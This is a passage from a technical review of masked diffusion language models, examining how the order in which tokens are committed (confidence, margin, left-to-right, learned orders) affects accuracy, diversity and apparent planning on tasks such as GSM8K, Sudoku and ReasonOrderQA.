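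Each additional blank like B requires the rare token to be drawn at A one more time, so in a block of 32 with 31 such blanks, it would have to be drawn 32 times in a row. Jeon and colleagues prove a similar result for $m$ independent blanks that share one distribution, in which the best candidate has probability $c$ at the chosen temperature. Each draw differs from the best candidate with probability $1-c$, but the program commits something other than the best candidate with probability only $(1-c)^m$.

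Their alternative, top-probability position selection, reverses the order of the two operations. The program picks the blank whose best candidate has the highest probability, then draws a token there and keeps it, whatever it is. In the example, it picks A, where it draws and keeps the rare token with probability 0.1. Che and colleagues made essentially the same change in their study of gender in stories. At temperature zero the two rules are identical because every draw is the best candidate.

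The filtering is equally clear in LLaDA. On GSM8K, with blocks of 32 and a temperature of 1.2, 36.2 percent of the tokens committed under the alternative rule were not the model's top prediction, compared with 1.1 percent under low-confidence remasking. Those 1.1 percent were mostly near the end of a block, where few blanks remained to choose from. At a temperature of 0.6, with up to 64 attempts per problem, the alternative rule raised Pass@k to about the same level as left-to-right order on all four tests, for both LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5.

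### Weighing the two explanations

The alternative rule also fills confident blanks first, so it can still postpone the uncertain ones. If postponement were the main cause of the loss, switching to it should not have recovered so much of the loss.

There is also a theoretical reason why postponement need not reduce variety. Suppose a solution follows a common method with probability 0.7 and a rarer one with probability 0.3, and the two versions differ in every word. Whichever blank the program fills first, an unfiltered draw picks the rarer method's word 30 percent of the time, and that word determines all the others, including the connective. A postponed connective therefore has no entropy left when the program reaches it, but the solutions are still as varied, because the first word already determined the method.

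With filtering, the rarer method remains only if the word drawn for every blank comes from it. For a passage of ten words, the probability is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. Low entropy at the connectives can therefore occur with either full variety or almost none. Ni and colleagues also found that entropy averaged over all tokens was about the same in both orders, which is consistent with the uncertainty having moved to other words.

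Some of their other results fit both explanations. A longer block lets the program postpone more, but it also gives every unlikely draw more competitors. Free order needed a higher temperature than left-to-right order to reach its best coverage, as one would expect if the filter cancels much of the temperature's effect, but its coverage was still lower.

They also tried ranking blanks by margin and by entropy. Neither score depends on which token the program draws, so these rules should not filter the draws. Both gave better coverage than ranking by confidence and slightly lower accuracy on a single attempt, as expected from weaker filtering. But both stayed somewhat below left-to-right order, so the order itself may account for part of the gap.

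Random order doesn't filter by probability either, but its coverage is about as low as free order's because it produces incoherent text. The program often has to choose a word with almost no context nearby, and the resulting answers contain broken formulas.

Overall, filtering explains most of the loss better than postponement does. A more direct test would measure the entropy of the connectives under the alternative rule. If the entropy drops as far as it does under low-confidence remasking while coverage stays high, postponement can't be the main cause of the loss.

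The filter also makes the small advantage of free order on single attempts harder to interpret. It makes the choice of tokens nearly greedy, which tends to help when only one attempt counts, and left-to-right decoding at 0.6 lacks this benefit.

### Starting with the most uncertain blank

Jeon and colleagues then used the choice of order to add variety. Their entropy-guided initialisation first fills the blank that has the highest entropy, sampling its token at a temperature of 0.9, and then follows the alternative rule at a temperature of 0.6.

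With 64 attempts at the HumanEval problems that a single deterministic run failed to solve, the new start solved 69.7 percent and left-to-right order solved 54.5 percent. On GSM8K, the figures were 94.0 and 93.0 percent. Raising the temperature for only the first token of left-to-right decoding made little difference, so the choice of position seems to matter.

They also used the new start to generate answers for reinforcement learning. It beat left-to-right generation by 0.6 to 3.6 points in all twelve comparisons (three training methods on four tests). These gains are less certain than their consistency suggests, because the team reported the best of ten checkpoints as scored on the test problems. On HumanEval, the gains amount to two or three problems.

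### Letting the program take tokens back

If an order does harm because the program can't undo early choices, letting it undo them should help. Frković and colleagues tested three methods that allow this. The strongest, WINO, estimates the probability each committed token would have if its position were blank again, and clears the token if that probability is below a threshold.

With blocks of 32 tokens, WINO's best average accuracy over four tests was higher than that of the threshold method Fast-dLLM by about 0.4 points for LLaDA and 0.5 for Dream. With blocks of 128, the gains were 1.3 and 1.5 points, but WINO still scored below Fast-dLLM with blocks of 32, so shorter blocks helped more than WINO's ability to revise.

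LLaDA restored the same token at 75 to 90 percent of the cleared positions, and Dream did so at 80 to 95 percent. To test whether the surrounding words caused this, the team also cleared the token's neighbours, or the tokens committed at the same or the next step. The models restored the same token at least as often. This is evidence against the explanation but does not rule it out, because most of the later text was still in place.

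WINO also reduces variety. At a temperature of 0.8, it improved LLaDA's accuracy by about 2.6 points with one attempt but by only 0.7 points with 64 attempts. It is a further filter that removes unlikely tokens the program has already committed. On MATH-500, the average entropy at the positions WINO cleared was 1.15 when the program first filled them and 0.43 when it refilled them.

Revision was more useful with dUltra, a faster decoder that decides at random whether to fill each blank, using a probability set by a trained network. Adding WINO raised accuracy by about 3.2 points and required two extra passes through the network. The benefit of taking tokens back therefore depends on how many poor choices the decoder makes when it first fills the blanks.

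### An order taken from the correct answer

Asano, Kozuno and colleagues (2026), in *Where-to-Unmask*, estimated how much a better order could gain by letting the program use the answer key. They fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream separately on four datasets, including StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. At each step, the program fills one blank with the model's most probable token. It chooses the blank by a score called Gt-Margin. With $x_i^*$ for the correct token at position $i$, the score is

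$$g_i=p_i(x_i^*)-\max_{v\ne x_i^*}p_i(v)$$

The program fills the blank with the highest score. A positive score means that the model's first choice is correct.

The table shows accuracy in percent for LLaDA. The last row is a trained planner that works without the answer key.

| Order | GSM8K | MATH | Sudoku | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Left to right | 50.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
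| Confidence | 60.0 | 21.5 | 10.5 | 63.5 |
| Margin | 60.5 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 65.5 |
| Gt-Margin | 84.5 | 41.5 | 99.5 | 84.0 |
| Planner | 70.5 | 28.5 | 8.5 | 68.5 |

The program never copies a token from the answer key, but the Gt-Margin score still gives it information about the answer. Suppose that at one blank the model assigns probability 0.50 to a wrong digit and 0.45 to the correct one. At another blank, it assigns 0.30 to the correct word and 0.10 to the next most likely word. Ranking by confidence fills in the wrong digit first. Gt-Margin scores the blanks −0.05 (0.45 − 0.50) and 0.20 (0.30 − 0.10), so the program fills in the correct word first and leaves the digit until more of the text is filled in.

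On a yes-or-no question, the program can leave the final answer blank for as long as the model assigns the wrong answer a higher probability. The Gt-Margin results therefore show what the model can do when something else identifies its mistakes, and they overstate what it could gain from order alone.

The order matters most in the early steps. Replacing Gt-Margin with another order in a single tenth of the steps usually hurt performance most when that tenth came early. Using Gt-Margin for only the first half of the steps preserved most of the gain.

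The planner is a second copy of LLaDA, trained to imitate the Gt-Margin ranking from the partly filled canvas and the model's current guesses. It sets the order for the first half of the steps, and ranking by margin sets it for the rest. Compared with margin alone, the planner gained 10.0 points on GSM8K and 10.5 on MATH, a little under half of Gt-Margin's gains. On StrategyQA it achieved about a sixth of Gt-Margin's gain. On Sudoku it did slightly worse than margin, so nearly all of Gt-Margin's gain there may depend on having the answer key. The planner also adds a second large network, so some of its success may come from recognising likely errors.

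### Learning an order for a finished model

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Thoughts*, trained a much smaller network to choose the order and left the diffusion model unchanged. During training, their method, Self-Aware Scheduling, reveals a correct text $x$ one token at a time in some order $i_1,\dots,i_L$. The reward is the log-probability that the model gives to the text in that order:

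$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p\big(x^{i_t}\mid x^{i_1},\dots,x^{i_{t-1}}\big)$$

The network thus learns which order suits the model's predictions best. With an exact model, there would be nothing to learn.

The team tested this on Sudoku with a 1-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on a million puzzles. The model solved 62.7 percent of the test puzzles when it filled the cells in random order, 82.0 percent when it ranked them by confidence, 76.6 percent with an order based on how people solve Sudoku, and 91.8 percent with the learned order. The team then trained the diffusion model further on each of the last two orders. Accuracy rose to 97.8 percent with the human order and 97.5 percent with the learned one.

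They also report that the learned order is closer to the human order than the confidence order is, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.735 against 0.514, after allowing for interchangeable moves. But they report a positive τ for only 59 percent of the puzzles under the learned order. Since τ can't exceed 1, an average above 0.59 would then be impossible, so at least one of these figures seems to be wrong.

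For LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the method raised accuracy from 64 to 76 percent on GSM8K and from 39.5 to 41 percent on MBPP. The GSM8K gain may depend on decoding without blocks. When Xu and colleagues trained the ordering network on code and tested it on mathematics, it beat the best hand-written rule by 8.5 points when decoding 256 tokens without blocks. With blocks of 64 and 32 tokens, the advantage was only 0.3 and 0.8 points, although accuracy was higher, at about 80 percent instead of 71. Early end-of-sequence tokens do the most damage when there are no blocks, so the network may gain much of its advantage by avoiding them.

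### Learning the order and the model together

*Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (Hong, Lee and Ye, 2026) trains the order and the model together from scratch. Ordinary training hides every token with the same probability $t$. The paper's model, LoMDM, hides token $i$ with probability $t^{a_i}$, where a small network computes the exponent $a_i$ from the whole text. At $t=0.5$, a token with an exponent of 1.2 is hidden 44 percent of the time, and one with an exponent of 0.3 is hidden 81 percent of the time. A token with a larger exponent tends to stay visible longer as masking increases, so the model tends to fill it in earlier when generating text.

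The complete text doesn't exist when the model is writing, so another small network has to estimate the exponents from the partly masked text. The training loss penalises differences between the two networks.

The table compares small models by perplexity, where lower is better. The diffusion figures are upper bounds.

| Model | One Billion Words | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 22.8 | 17.5 |
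| Ordinary masked diffusion | 31.8 | 23.2 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 4 | 28.2 | 20.7 |
| LoMDM | 27.2 | 20.4 |

LoMDM beats the other diffusion models, including one that writes almost from left to right, but it does not beat the autoregressive model. It does beat the autoregressive model on four of seven other test sets.

The learned order also helps when the model generates text. Hong and colleagues generated texts in 1,024 steps and scored them with GPT-2 Large, an older autoregressive model. Perplexity rose from 38.9 to 44.4 when they switched off the learned priorities and kept the rest of LoMDM.

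LoMDM's learned priorities correlate positively with the probability the model gives to the correct token, so the learned order also tends to put easy tokens first. The loss encourages this because it multiplies each token's prediction error by the token's priority, so giving high priority to well-predicted tokens lowers the loss.

### Why a valuable order need not reflect a plan

An order can work well without coming from the model. Left-to-right order is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any plan in the model, yet it finds more solutions than low-confidence remasking. Gt-Margin produces the largest gains, and its order comes partly from an answer key that the model is not given. The human order for Sudoku did worse than confidence at first but became the best after further training, which changed only the model. An order's value depends on how well the model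 predicts in the contexts the order creates, and on how the program draws and keeps tokens.

A plan wouldn't necessarily make one order better than another. If the model had determined every word of an answer from the prompt, each token would be nearly certain from the start, and the program could fill them in any order with little loss of accuracy. The large effects of order on GSM8K and Sudoku therefore suggest that the model often has not determined the whole answer in advance.

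## Tasks whose logical order is known

In Sudoku and arithmetic, some steps depend on others, so researchers can compare a model's commitment order with a standard independent of the model's own probabilities. Ordinary prose has no such standard, because nobody can say which word a writer should settle first.

### Why some Sudoku cells come first

A Sudoku puzzle is a grid with some digits given. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit once. The usual grid is nine by nine, but some studies use a four-by-four grid with the digits 1 to 4 and two-by-two boxes.

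Suppose the top row of a 4×4 Sudoku reads 1, A, B, C, where the letters stand for blanks. The column of A already contains a 3 and a 4, so A must be 2. The column of C contains a 3, so C could be 2 or 4, while B could still be 2, 3 or 4. Once A is filled in, C must be 4, which leaves 3 for B. A solver who works only by eliminating digits therefore has to fill the blanks in the order A, C, B.

Other techniques allow other orders. A solver looking for where the 3 can go will see that the columns containing A and C already have one, and can write it at B immediately. Which orders count as logical in Sudoku therefore depends on the chosen set of techniques.

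The clues of a proper puzzle determine the whole grid, so a model with exact probabilities would be certain of every digit from the start and could fill in the cells in any order. Order matters in practice because a network can work out only some of the cells in a single pass.

### A small model trained only on puzzles

The best-known Sudoku result comes from Kim and colleagues, who used the puzzles to test their argument that a good order avoids intractable subproblems. Their model had 6 million parameters and, unlike language models such as LLaDA, was trained only on Sudoku puzzles, which could all be solved with seven fixed strategies and without trial and error. For Zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house and owns what, they used a model with 19 million parameters. The autoregressive models in the comparison had 42 million. The table gives the percentage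 of puzzles solved.

| Model and order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random | 6.88 | 3.62 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion, by confidence | 18.51 | 9.44 | 98.5 |
| Diffusion, by margin | 89.49 | 49.88 | 98.3 |
| Autoregressive, no order taught | 9.73 | not reported | 80.3 |
| Autoregressive, solving order taught | 87.18 | 32.57 | 91.2 |

The rise from about 7 to nearly 90 percent thus depends on ranking cells by margin, the difference in probability between the two most likely digits. Ranking by confidence, as LLaDA does, reached only 18.51 percent. Kim and colleagues explain that two digits are often plausible for the same Sudoku cell, and ranking by confidence can place such a cell too high.

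This explanation applies only to cells the model is unsure about. If a cell's most likely digit has probability $c$, the second most likely has at most $1-c$, so the margin is at least $2c-1$. A cell with a confidence $c$ of 0.99 therefore has a margin of at least 0.98, and any cell that the margin rule prefers to it must also have a confidence of at least 0.98. The two rules can differ sharply only when the program has to fill cells in which no digit is clearly the most likely. This may have happened less often on Zebra puzzles, where the rules did equally well.

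The size of the gain also depends on the puzzles. Kim and colleagues note that a diffusion model of the same size had used plain confidence to solve every puzzle in an earlier dataset, and conclude that those puzzles were much easier.

The harder set contains puzzles that need a strategy missing from training, trial and error, or both. Using the margin rule, the program solved half of them, even though it can't change a digit once it has placed it. Where a puzzle required trial and error, the network must have done the equivalent within its passes or guessed correctly. The paper doesn't separate the two kinds of hard puzzle, so the result doesn't show how often this happened.

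All these figures measure accuracy. The model did about as well as an autoregressive model that had learned a solving order for each puzzle. This suggests that the model's own order was good, but not that it matched the learned one. Xu and colleagues compared orders directly and found that confidence order agreed only moderately with a human solving order.

### What "easier cells first" means

Zhong and colleagues state that masked diffusion models tend to fill easier Sudoku blanks first, a strategy they call easy-to-hard. They describe these blanks as high-certainty "anchor points". But if "easier" means that the model is more certain, the statement is true by construction, because the decoder selects the tokens the model is most certain about. An independent measure of difficulty could be the number of digits that the rules still allow in a cell when the decoder fills it.

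The report on the Sudoku experiment gives accuracy but not the order in which the models filled in the cells. The experiment used 150 randomly generated nine-by-nine puzzles, 50 for training and 100 for testing. Dream's accuracy rose from 9 to 80 percent after ten passes over the training puzzles. The autoregressive Qwen3-8B rose from 0 to 17 percent after twenty passes and needed fifty to reach 55 percent. On a second puzzle, a grid of interlocking equations, LLaDA-8B-Instruct reached 42 percent and Dream 40 percent after five passes, while Qwen3-8B had solved none by then.

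These models evidently learn such puzzles from few examples, but the order in which they fill the blanks may not be the reason. They can also use information from both sides of a blank, and the comparison changes both this and the order. Decoding the trained Dream model strictly from left to right would separate the two effects.

LLaDA2-flash solved 78 percent of the puzzles without any training on them, and it can't have filled the whole grid from easy to hard. It writes in blocks of 32 tokens, and the 81 digits alone take up more than two blocks at one token each, so the model has to finish the upper rows before it starts the lower ones, however easy the lower ones are.

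A recorded order would also need careful scoring, because the prompt asks for the completed grid, including the given digits. In the puzzle the paper prints, 40 of the 81 digits are given. A model that copied those first and then filled the puzzle's blanks in random order would seem to go from easy to hard.

### School mathematics against Sudoku

Huang and colleagues compared decoding rules on GSM8K and Sudoku, which seem to call for opposite orders. GSM8K problems require one calculation after another, while a Sudoku grid has no natural direction. The table shows accuracy in percent for LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The Sudoku test used 501 four-by-four puzzles. The standard canvas had 256 positions for GSM8K and 128 for Sudoku, and block decoding always used eight blocks.

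| Rule | GSM8K | GSM8K, canvas of 512 | Sudoku | Sudoku, canvas of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.8 | not reported | 2.2 | not reported |
| Confidence | 59.1 | 58.2 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Margin | 58.3 | not reported | 26.6 | not reported |
| Entropy | 60.9 | not reported | 1.6 | not reported |
| Confidence in blocks | 77.9 | 75.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the standard canvas, decoding in blocks scores 18.8 points higher than free confidence order on GSM8K, but 23.8 points lower on Sudoku. Huang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning benefits from a rough left-to-right order, while planning tasks benefit from an unrestricted order.

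The Sudoku half of this conclusion is fragile. Ranking by entropy leaves the order just as free but solves almost no puzzles. Free confidence order also drops to zero on the longer canvas, where the same model solves 26.0 percent when the score favours rarer tokens. Dream solves 0.2 percent of the puzzles in random order and none under the other rules. With puzzles this small, block decoding's score of exactly zero may be partly due to answers in the wrong format, which a breakdown of the errors would confirm or rule out.

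### How much of the gap is due to early EOS

The 18.8-point gap on GSM8K may not come from the order of the reasoning, because blocks also prevent EOS overflow. Liu and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost in free decoding by banning EOS, and changing the padding removed the gap in the Rainbow Padding experiments.

Huang and colleagues found similar results in their own tests. Their decoder UNCODE scored 79.2 percent with its usual position weight and 77.7 percent with a weight four times as strong, which makes decoding nearly left to right. Strict left-to-right order, with the same preference for rarer tokens, scored 78.2 percent. Once the decoder is kept from filling the right-hand end of the canvas too early, the order of the remaining words seems to make little difference on GSM8K.

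If simple overflow explained the loss, doubling the canvas should have made it worse, but accuracy under the confidence rule barely changed (59.1 against 58.2 percent). The four worked examples in the prompt may have helped the model predict how long an answer should be. In that case, most answers would have had enough room, and the loss would need another explanation.

A problem about a dance teacher suggests one. She gives five classes on each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each, so she earns $7,425 a week. Under the confidence rule, LLaDA committed the final answer 2,975 early, before it had worked out the number of classes or students. The finished text gives 195 students and the equation $195\times15=2{,}975$. The product is actually 2,925, so the answer is wrong even for that number of students.

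Huang and colleagues found a wider pattern of this kind, in which the confidence rule committed answer tokens early, while their entropy was still high. Early EOS tokens could cause this even without shortening the answer. The model tends to fill blanks beside visible tokens first, and the final number is near the end of the text, so once EOS marks the end, the model is likely to fill in the result before the steps that lead to it.

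Early EOS would then cause the premature answer. Most of the GSM8K gap probably depends on early EOS, and some of that damage may come from committing the answer before the reasoning. Recording when the program commits the final number, with and without a ban on EOS, would show how much of the damage comes from this reversed order.

### Asking for the answer first

A more direct test is to ask for a text whose written order conflicts with its logical order. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) told models to state the answer first and explain it afterwards. An autoregressive model then has to write the answer before any of the reasoning. A diffusion model could leave the answer masked until it has filled in the reasoning to its right.

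They tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, Dream and the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The diffusion models had an undivided canvas of 256 positions and committed one token per step. On GSM8K, LLaDA got about 55 percent right with either prompt. Qwen got only about 23 percent when it had to answer first. Asking for the reasoning first added about 2 points for LLaDA, 46 for Dream and 67 for Qwen. (The text of the paper calls some of these gaps relative drops, but its chart seems to show points.)

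Dream's large gap is consistent with its stronger tendency to fill in text from the left, where the answer now appears. Yu and colleagues attribute it to Dream's autoregressive origins.

The ReasonOrderQA benchmark is designed to separate finding information from calculating with it. Each of its 1,000 problems has three or four numbers, called keys, hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model has to find the keys and put them into a formula. The formulas have four levels of difficulty, D1 to D4, and the numbers also get larger, from at most 20 at D1 to at most 100 at D3 and D4. In the answer-first version, the model writes the answer, then the reasoning, then the list of keys, which is the reverse of the logical order.

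| Model and decoding order | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, by margin | 74.7% | 60.0% |
| LLaDA, by confidence | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, by entropy | 60.4% | 54.5% |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |

Qwen does far better when it can reason before answering than when it can't. Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's stability to its decoding rule. In their account, reasoning tokens are simpler and their confidence rises sooner, so the program commits them first and the answer benefits from them.

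The table supports only part of this explanation. When LLaDA decodes strictly from left to right, it writes the answer before any reasoning, as Qwen does, and still scores 17.8 points higher than Qwen. Confidence order adds another 10.1 points. Well over half of LLaDA's advantage therefore does not come from postponing the answer. When the answer has to come first, random order, which can't favour simple tokens, also loses slightly less of its accuracy (15 percent) than confidence order does (17 percent).

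### When the answer and the keys appear

Yu and colleagues recorded the step at which the program finished committing the answer. They also checked the model's proposed list of keys at every step, including proposals the program had not committed, and recorded when the list was almost all correct (an average F1 score of 0.95, combining precision and recall). The table combines the two measurements for answer-first prompts on the 256-position canvas.

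| Level | Formula | Accuracy | Answer committed, left to right | Answer committed, by confidence | Keys correct in proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | $X+Y+Z$ | 99% | step 10.0 | step 10.1 | step 87 |
| D2 | $X+Y-Z$ | about 55% | step 10.1 | step 12.8 | step 49 |
| D3 | $(X+Y)\times Z$ | about 35% | step 11.9 | step 63.1 | step 63 |
| D4 | $(X-Y\times Z)\times W$ | 1% | step 13.4 | step 203.1 | step 20 |

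The model commits harder answers clearly later under the confidence rule, but hardly later at all when it decodes from left to right. This finding isn't circular, because the difficulty levels come from the formulas and not from the model. It would be circular under an appendix's definition of a difficult token as one that takes many steps to reach high confidence. The pattern is weaker on MATH-500, where the model commits answers at about step 49 for the easiest level and step 72 for the hardest.

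The model's confidence rises accordingly. At D1, it becomes highly confident about the answer positions within about ten steps, and about most of the reasoning soon after. At D4, it stays uncertain about the answer until about step 200, and its confidence also rises slowly at many other positions. Averaged over the run, confidence in the answer is about 0.99 at D1 and 0.55 at D4. This includes the steps after the program has committed the answer, so committing early may itself raise the average.

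But an answer that is filled in late does not necessarily follow from the written reasoning. At D1 and D2, which make up 63 percent of the benchmark, the program commits the answer long before the model can propose the right list of keys. At D1 the answer is still almost always right, so the network must have found the three numbers in the passage and added them internally, in which case the order on the canvas differs from the order of the calculation.

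At D4 the answer comes after the keys but is almost never correct, so D3 is the main evidence that the delay helps. Accuracy at D3 rises from about 25 percent at step 20 to 35 percent by the end, and it keeps rising after the model has found the keys. But the model committed the correct D3 answers at about step 30 on average. Since the average for all D3 answers is 63.1, the wrong ones must have come at about step 80. Early answers were more often right, probably because those instances were easier, but there is no evidence in the figures that waiting longer improved an individual answer.

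### Where the effect fails

Yu and colleagues identify two conditions under which LLaDA loses its advantage. One is when the answer is barely harder than the steps before it. At D2, subtracting is barely harder than finding the keys, so the model fills in the answer early and accuracy stops improving after about step 20.

The model needed more steps to find the right keys on a longer canvas. With 64 positions, its proposals contained them after 4 to 11 steps at every level. With 256 positions, this took 49 to 87 steps at the first three levels, and accuracy improved less afterwards. Yu and colleagues suggest that comparing the difficulty of many tokens at once is harder for the model.

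Part of the delay arises because a longer canvas takes more steps to fill. If the short runs also committed one token per step, the D1 keys appeared after 17 percent of the run on the short canvas and 34 percent on the long one, a twofold rather than eightfold increase. At D4, the keys appeared after a smaller share of the run on the long canvas than on the short one. Padding could account for some of the remaining delay, because a longer canvas has more empty space at the end, which the model may spend many early steps filling with EOS tokens.

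### When the easy token is also the prior one

In most of these tasks, the token that logically comes first is also the easiest to predict. A Sudoku cell with only one possible digit can be deduced immediately, and the model can be confident about it for the same reason. A key that the model only has to copy from a passage is easier to predict than a product that depends on it. A model that followed the logic of the task would therefore fill in tokens in much the same order as a decoder that took the easiest ones first.

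The evidence is more informative when the easiest tokens to predict don't come first logically. On Kim and No's addition problems with long chains of carries, LLaDA made errors when it filled in the digits in order of confidence, but avoided them when it followed the carries from right to left. In ReasonOrderQA at D1, the sum depends on the keys but is easy enough for the network to work out in its first few passes, and the program committed the sum first.

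A stronger test would keep the logic of a problem fixed and change only which part is easy to predict. For example, researchers could state the correct result in the prompt and ask the model to derive it. The derivation would still logically come before the result, but the result would now be the easiest part to predict. If the model then filled in the result first, the order would follow ease of prediction rather than the logic of the derivation.

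## Whether the order shows a plan or only confidence

Gong and colleagues interpret it as planning when a masked diffusion model fills in later code before earlier code. Huang and colleagues interpret similar recordings as a decoder filling in the easiest tokens first. Under the first interpretation, the tokens filled in early show what the model has settled about the whole text, while under the second they show only which tokens are easy to predict from what is visible. To choose between the two, we need a definition of "plan" that an experiment could contradict.

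### What would count as a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning for autoregressive models. A model plans for a word if it has an internal representation of the word that causes it both to write the word later and to write something beforehand that allows the word to follow. For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans to write "accountant" will write "an" rather than "a".

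Being able to predict a model's later text is not enough to show that the model has a plan. After a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, its next numbers are very predictable, but it needs no plan to produce them. Similarly, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next in any case, so the representation doesn't affect the text before the name.

In a masked diffusion model, "later" has to refer to when text is filled in, not where it appears. A plan is then information the model holds about text that is still blank, and that information causes the text the program later commits. A committed token is not a plan in this sense. An early "she" would constrain the rest of a story even if the model had settled nothing else about it.

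The standard decoder also limits how a plan can act, because only the canvas passes from one step to the next. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how the network recomputes its hidden states, its internal lists of numbers, at every step. If the network represents "accountant" at step 3, that representation can affect later steps only through the tokens it leads the program to commit. A plan to use the word later can therefore persist only through committed tokens that leave room for it.

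### Committed, predicted and internal

Commitment order records when the program fixes each token. It doesn't record what the network predicts for the remaining blanks or what its hidden states contain. In the six-blank example at the start, "Paris" was the network's leading candidate for position 4 from the first step, although the program committed EOS and the full stop first. The order alone would suggest that the model settled the ending before the content.

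The step at which the program commits an answer is a poor guide to when the model worked it out. Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Diffusion Language Model Knows the Answer Before It Decodes*, found that in many cases the correct answer can be identified by the halfway point of decoding, before the program has committed it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the program commits a final answer while the reasoning that precedes it in the text is still unresolved.

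In the experiment with partly masked Wikipedia passages, Lu also recorded predictions and hidden states. A prediction counts as settled once it stops changing. Numbers settled after 3.4 steps on average, nouns after 4.1, verbs after 4.5, and function words and punctuation after about 5. Predictions that settled early could still be wrong. In one run, predictions that never changed from the first step were correct 62 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for those that settled between steps 5 and 9.

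Lu trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict properties of the missing word from the hidden states in the network's final layer. At the first step, the probes identified the word's part of speech 57.9 percent of the time and the word itself 13.4 percent of the time. By the last step, these figures had risen to only 60.2 and 15.5 percent.

This suggests that a grammatical outline exists before the words do. But there are only a few parts of speech, while the word probe had about 3,400 options, and a third of the test words never appeared in its training data. Lu therefore relies only on the order of the two results, not on the size of the gap between them. The 60 percent of each passage that was visible also reveals much of the grammar, so the result is weak evidence about text that starts fully masked.

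A successful probe does not show that a model plans, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had autoregressive models from three families complete rhyming couplets. In all three families, probes could recover information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. To test whether the models used it, Ma and Rui replaced the internal activity at that point with activity from another run. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information there, while the other models kept relying on the word they had to rhyme with.

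*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that a blank still has a hidden state before it is filled, and the network can use that state when it predicts other positions. A draft of a later word could therefore influence an earlier word within the same step, and the order in which the blanks are filled would not show this influence.

### The argument for a plan

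One reason to read the order as a plan is that the network predicts every blank at once and can use context from both sides, so it could work out a distant word before a nearby one. Gong and colleagues argue that the model itself can determine how closely it follows left-to-right order. Zhong and colleagues say the model builds its "structural backbone" from the parts of the text it predicts with high confidence. Wang and colleagues compare LLaDA's tendency to fill in names first to the way people describing a set of facts decide what to mention before they compose the sentence.

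The best evidence for this view would be an early token's position, more than its identity. When the prompt contains "Bedford Autodrome", copying explains why LLaDA predicts that the name will appear somewhere in the answer, but not why it should start at position 9 instead of 8 or 10. To predict that position with near certainty, the network must have already determined how many tokens come before the name, and so part of the sentence's layout.

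However, this argument depends on the probability as well as the order. The standard rule always fills the blank with the highest confidence, even if that confidence is only 0.3. A name filled first at 0.3 shows only that the model was even less confident about the other blanks. If the name is filled first at 0.95 with no visible text nearby, the model has probably settled on a layout. The WebNLG class averages record only the steps, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

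The backbone that Zhong and colleagues describe can't span a whole answer either, because LLaDA2-flash finishes each short block before it starts the next. Another of their results suggests that the model works out its answers gradually. On mathematics and knowledge questions, it committed more and more tokens per step as a correct answer progressed, but not as an incorrect one did. If the model had settled the whole answer at the outset, it should have been able to fill in the early blocks as quickly as the later ones. The later blocks may also be faster because they repeat more of the earlier text.

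### The argument for confidence alone

Confidence alone can explain the main recorded patterns, regardless of what the answer means. Huang and colleagues attribute the U-shaped order to attention that favours nearby positions, which raises confidence next to the prompt and the EOS tokens at the far end. The experiments with padding and inserted tokens support the confidence explanation most directly, because both changed the order without changing the problem.

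Kim and colleagues, in *Early Decisions Matter*, use the term "proximity bias" for the tendency to fill in blanks near recently committed tokens. They ran LLaDA-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with an undivided canvas of 256 positions and 128 steps, committing two tokens per step. On average, decoding started at the last position and moved back towards the prompt, staying close to the positions filled at the previous step. They describe this order as autoregressive decoding in reverse. EOS made up more than half of the committed tokens at most steps.

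Huang and colleagues found a U-shaped pattern on the same test with the same model and canvas length. Their prompts included four worked examples, which may have made the beginning of the answer easier to predict. If so, the order depends heavily on the prompt's format.

In these runs, giving the model more steps made it harder for it to carry out a plan, even though extra steps should help by letting it take more of its own text into account.

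| Steps for 256 positions | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 46.6% | 19.2% | 42.2% | 71.2% |
| 64 | 32.1% | 17.0% | 41.4% | 68.4% |
| 128 | 23.3% | 15.2% | 41.8% | 70.5% |

With 32 steps, the program commits eight tokens at a time, and GSM8K answers averaged 99 EOS tokens. With 128 steps they averaged 144.6, which cut the space for the answer from 157 tokens to 111. The network's first pass is identical in both cases because it receives the same prompt and the same blank canvas, so any plan for the length formed in that pass would also have been identical. Since the finished lengths differ so much, the decoding schedule must have overridden any such plan.

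### How early commitments steer the rest

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the opening steps affected the final answer, but this isn't evidence of a plan, because the runs began at random positions. The team reran openings from correct and incorrect runs, both with sampled tokens and with the remaining positions filled in random order. With random order, openings from correct runs led to a correct answer 50.2 percent of the time, against 34.4 percent for openings from incorrect runs. This gap was about half as large as with sampled tokens, so the later order matters too.

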